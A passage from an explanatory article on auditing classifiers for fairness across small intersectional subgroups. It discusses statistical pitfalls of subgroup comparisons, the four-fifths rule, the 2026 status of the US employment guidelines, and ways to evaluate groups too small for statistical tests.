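Comparing every pair of subgroups would take too many tests. Two sexes, four age bands and four ethnicities define 74 groups if we include groups that use only one or two of the attributes, and these form 2,701 pairs. The toolbox instead compares each group with its complementary group, which differs on every attribute, so women under 25 are compared with men aged 25 or over. That takes only 74 tests, but it leaves out women aged 25 or over and men under 25, so a gap could come from sex, age or their combination.

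This comparison can also miss the kind of gap that makes combinations worth checking. In the opening example, a classifier was 75% accurate for Black women and white men and 95% accurate for everyone else. The complementary group of Black women is white men, so the test would find no gap, although comparing Black women with all other groups combined would reveal one.

The toolbox's two case studies show why one performance measure is not enough. In a skin cancer dataset, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but AUC did not. The accuracy differences apparently arose mainly because the share of malignant lesions varied between subgroups.

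The other study used chest X-rays from 41,168 patients. The researchers built a test set of 1,757 images by sampling 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, or all available cases if there were fewer. One label was "no finding", for which a false positive is a sick patient classified as healthy. Specificity for this label differed significantly between racial groups but the AUC did not, so reporting only the AUC would have hidden the difference. The researchers observed that the model ranked patients about equally well in the groups compared, but that the same decision threshold produced different error rates.

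However, the lack of a significant AUC difference is only weak evidence that the classifier ranks images equally well across groups. Specificity was estimated from roughly 300 images per group, but the AUC also depended on the positives, of which each group had only about 35. If the AUC is about 0.8, a standard approximation gives a standard error of 0.065 for the difference between two such groups, so the test could easily miss a gap of 0.1.

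### What to do with groups that are too small

Many analysts leave out groups below some minimum size. Choi and colleagues mention that some studies use a minimum of 10, but groups of that size showed large false gaps in their simulations. Leaving a group out avoids a misleading percentage, but readers may assume that the classifier works for everyone. A report should at least name the omitted groups and give their sizes.

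New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits of selection rates by sex, ethnicity and their combinations. According to Holistic AI, an AI governance company, auditors may exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data if they still report the number of applicants and the selection rate. Readers can use those two numbers to calculate a confidence interval for the selection rate.

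But a percentage is the wrong kind of limit, because precision depends on the number of people in a group, not on their share of the data. The rule lets auditors exclude a category of 1,900 people from an audit of 100,000 applicants, although that is enough people for a precise estimate, but requires them to include a category of eight in an audit of 400.

Holistic AI also discusses merging small categories, such as Native Hawaiians and Native Americans, into "other". It warns that the merged group may still be too small, and that merging makes a problem in one of the original categories harder to find. For example, if a classifier is 70% accurate for 30 people in one category and 95% accurate for 120 in another, its accuracy for the merged group is 90%, which hides the low accuracy in the first category. Examples that the city published with an earlier draft of its rules kept small categories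 separate, including one with less than 1.5% of the workforce.

Merging categories is easier to justify when they have a natural order, as age bands do. People aged 75 to 79 probably resemble people aged 80 to 84 more than two unrelated ethnic groups resemble each other. The team should choose the wider bands before seeing the results, because otherwise it could merge a band where the classifier does badly with a neighbouring band where it does well. Dropping an attribute, such as by reporting on Hispanic women of all ages together, also makes groups larger but can hide gaps specific to a combination of attributes.

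Reporting a small group's result with a wide interval loses the least information. If the team also uses shrinkage, it should publish the shrunken estimate next to the group's own result, so readers can see how much data from people outside the group changed it. Privacy is a good reason not to report a small group separately, since a table that shows one readmission among two patients may reveal who was readmitted.

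None of these options makes the estimate for the original group more precise. That requires more data. Hispanic women over 80 made up 6 of the 5,000 hospital admissions, so a random sample would need about 83,000 admissions to include 100 of them. Recruiting from the group directly would take only 94 more cases. The chest X-ray study took this approach, sampling equal numbers from each racial group. Overall accuracy on such a test set doesn't describe the population, so the team has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of the population.

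Choi and colleagues caution that collecting more data from marginalised groups can reduce their privacy and expose them to more surveillance. If these harms are too great, a team may have to accept that it cannot measure the classifier's accuracy for those groups.

### Fine groups or enough data?

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that small subgroups pose a moral problem as well as a statistical one. Broad groups can hide harm to people who share several attributes, but the smaller the groups, the less anyone can verify about each. At the extreme, every person is a separate group, and the accuracy for each is either 0% or 100%.

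They propose three requirements for a fairness measure that has to work with small groups:

- Minimal justice: the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others.
- Consistent conceptualisation: the measure must apply the same idea of fairness to everyone, without exceptions for small groups.
- Incentive compatibility: the measure must not reward a team for collecting less data or for making predictions it knows to be wrong.

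Their answer is to check whether every group reaches the minimum accuracy described earlier, not whether all groups have the same accuracy. If the minimum is 80%, for example, then until there is evidence otherwise, the "optimist" presumes that every group reaches it and the "pessimist" presumes that at least one does not.

The optimist's version can reward having little data on a group, because sparse data rarely contradict the presumption. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in standard fairness datasets by removing part of the data from the group that determined the result. Both accuracy and the optimist's measure tended to rise as they kept more of the data, so they found no sign of it. This evidence is limited because they measured accuracy on all members of each group, including those used to train the models.

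The pessimist's version gives a team a reason to collect data, because the classifier can't pass without it. If a classifier's true accuracy for a group is 90%, the team needs about 83 test cases from that group to have an 80% chance of confirming that accuracy is at least 80%. Which version to use should depend on who would be harmed by a mistake. For a medical classifier that could miss a serious illness, the pessimist's version seems safer.

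Both versions need a better interval than the paper's Wald interval. If a classifier is right for all three members of a group, the Wald formula gives the pessimist a lower limit of 100%. If the classifier is wrong about the only member of another group, the formula gives the optimist an upper limit of 0%. The Wilson limits at the same confidence level are 53% and 73%, respectively.

Some people will also object to asking only whether a classifier is accurate enough for each group. A classifier that is 99% accurate for one group and 81% accurate for another meets a minimum of 80% for both, although its error rate is 19 times as high for the second group. A report can avoid settling this dispute by giving both the lowest accuracy that the data support and the gaps between groups.

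### The four-fifths rule

The best-known official standard for comparing groups comes from the American employment guidelines of 1978, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how adverse impact law may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

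The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups because it uses a simple ratio of pass rates. Suppose half of a large group passes a test, and a group of 10 has the same true pass rate. There is a 17% chance that three or fewer of the 10 will pass, which would put their pass rate below four-fifths of the large group's. If the true pass rate in both groups is 10%, there is a 35% chance that nobody in the smaller group will pass. The rule also misses real differences. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, there is a 49% chance that at least four of the 10 will pass, in which case the ratio will not be below four-fifths. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* makes both criticisms, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* repeats them for modern audits.

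The ratio also depends on whether an auditor counts successes or failures. Selection rates of 99% and 80% pass the rule, even though people in the second group are rejected 20 times as often. For the same reason, the rule is a poor standard for accuracy, since accuracies of 90% and 73% would pass.

Under the official text, a difference too small to fail the simple ratio test can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger difference may not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

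Combining results from several years can make a large difference. If 3 of 10 applicants from a group pass in one year, compared with half of everyone else, the one-sided p-value is 0.17. If the same thing happens for five years, 15 of 50 have passed and the p-value is 0.003. The calculation assumes that the procedure and the applicants stayed similar, so combining years would require more caution for a classifier that is retrained every year.

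The guidelines also discourage employers from avoiding the problem by not keeping records. If an employer has not kept the required data and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact. This addresses the incentive that worries Himmelreich and colleagues. The guidelines require records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but do not list combinations such as Black women.

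Small samples can also weaken statistical evidence in court. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a case in which a man argued that a promotion process disadvantaged men. The judge found the statistical evidence insufficient, partly because the sample was so small, and noted that the man provided no expert testimony to interpret it.

The future of the guidelines is uncertain. According to *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, by the law firm NT Lakis, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 concluded that their framework conflicts with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. OPM, the government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31. The firm expects little practical effect on private employers for now.

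The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes this plan as a statement of intent that does not change the law, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Any replacement that compares rates between small groups would have the same statistical problem.

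### Evidence that does not come from the group's results

The guidelines also consider more than selection rates. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact generally has to show that the procedure is valid, for example because its scores correlate with important parts of job performance or because it tests a representative sample of the work. The employer should also look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact. Researchers can ask similar questions about a classifier even when a group is too small for any statistical test.

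A review of a small subgroup can start with the classifier's features. Suppose a readmission classifier uses the number of emergency visits in the previous year, and the hospital learns that one community mostly uses a clinic that does not share its records. The classifier's data will undercount these patients' visits, so it will probably underestimate their risk. Six test results are too few to confirm or rule this out, but the hospital can check for missing visits by comparing its records with the clinic's.

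The decision procedure can matter as much as the features. The guidelines mention height requirements as a procedure that courts may find unrelated to a job. An auditor can use the heights of the general population to predict whom such a requirement excludes, even if only three members of a group have applied. To test a classifier, an auditor can change one input, such as language or postcode, in thousands of existing records and count how many predictions change. This test shows how the classifier uses that input, but not whether the changed predictions are wrong.

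In a very small group, experts can also review every case. A doctor who reads the files of three wrongly classified patients may find that all three were missing the same blood test, a pattern that a table of accuracies would not show. Finding a shared cause does not establish the error rate in the population, but it gives the team a specific problem to fix and to check for in other groups.

Finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence, because a classifier can use reasonable features and still work badly for a group in which those features relate differently to the outcome. If the checks find nothing, the report should state which checks the team made and list the group's accuracy as unknown.
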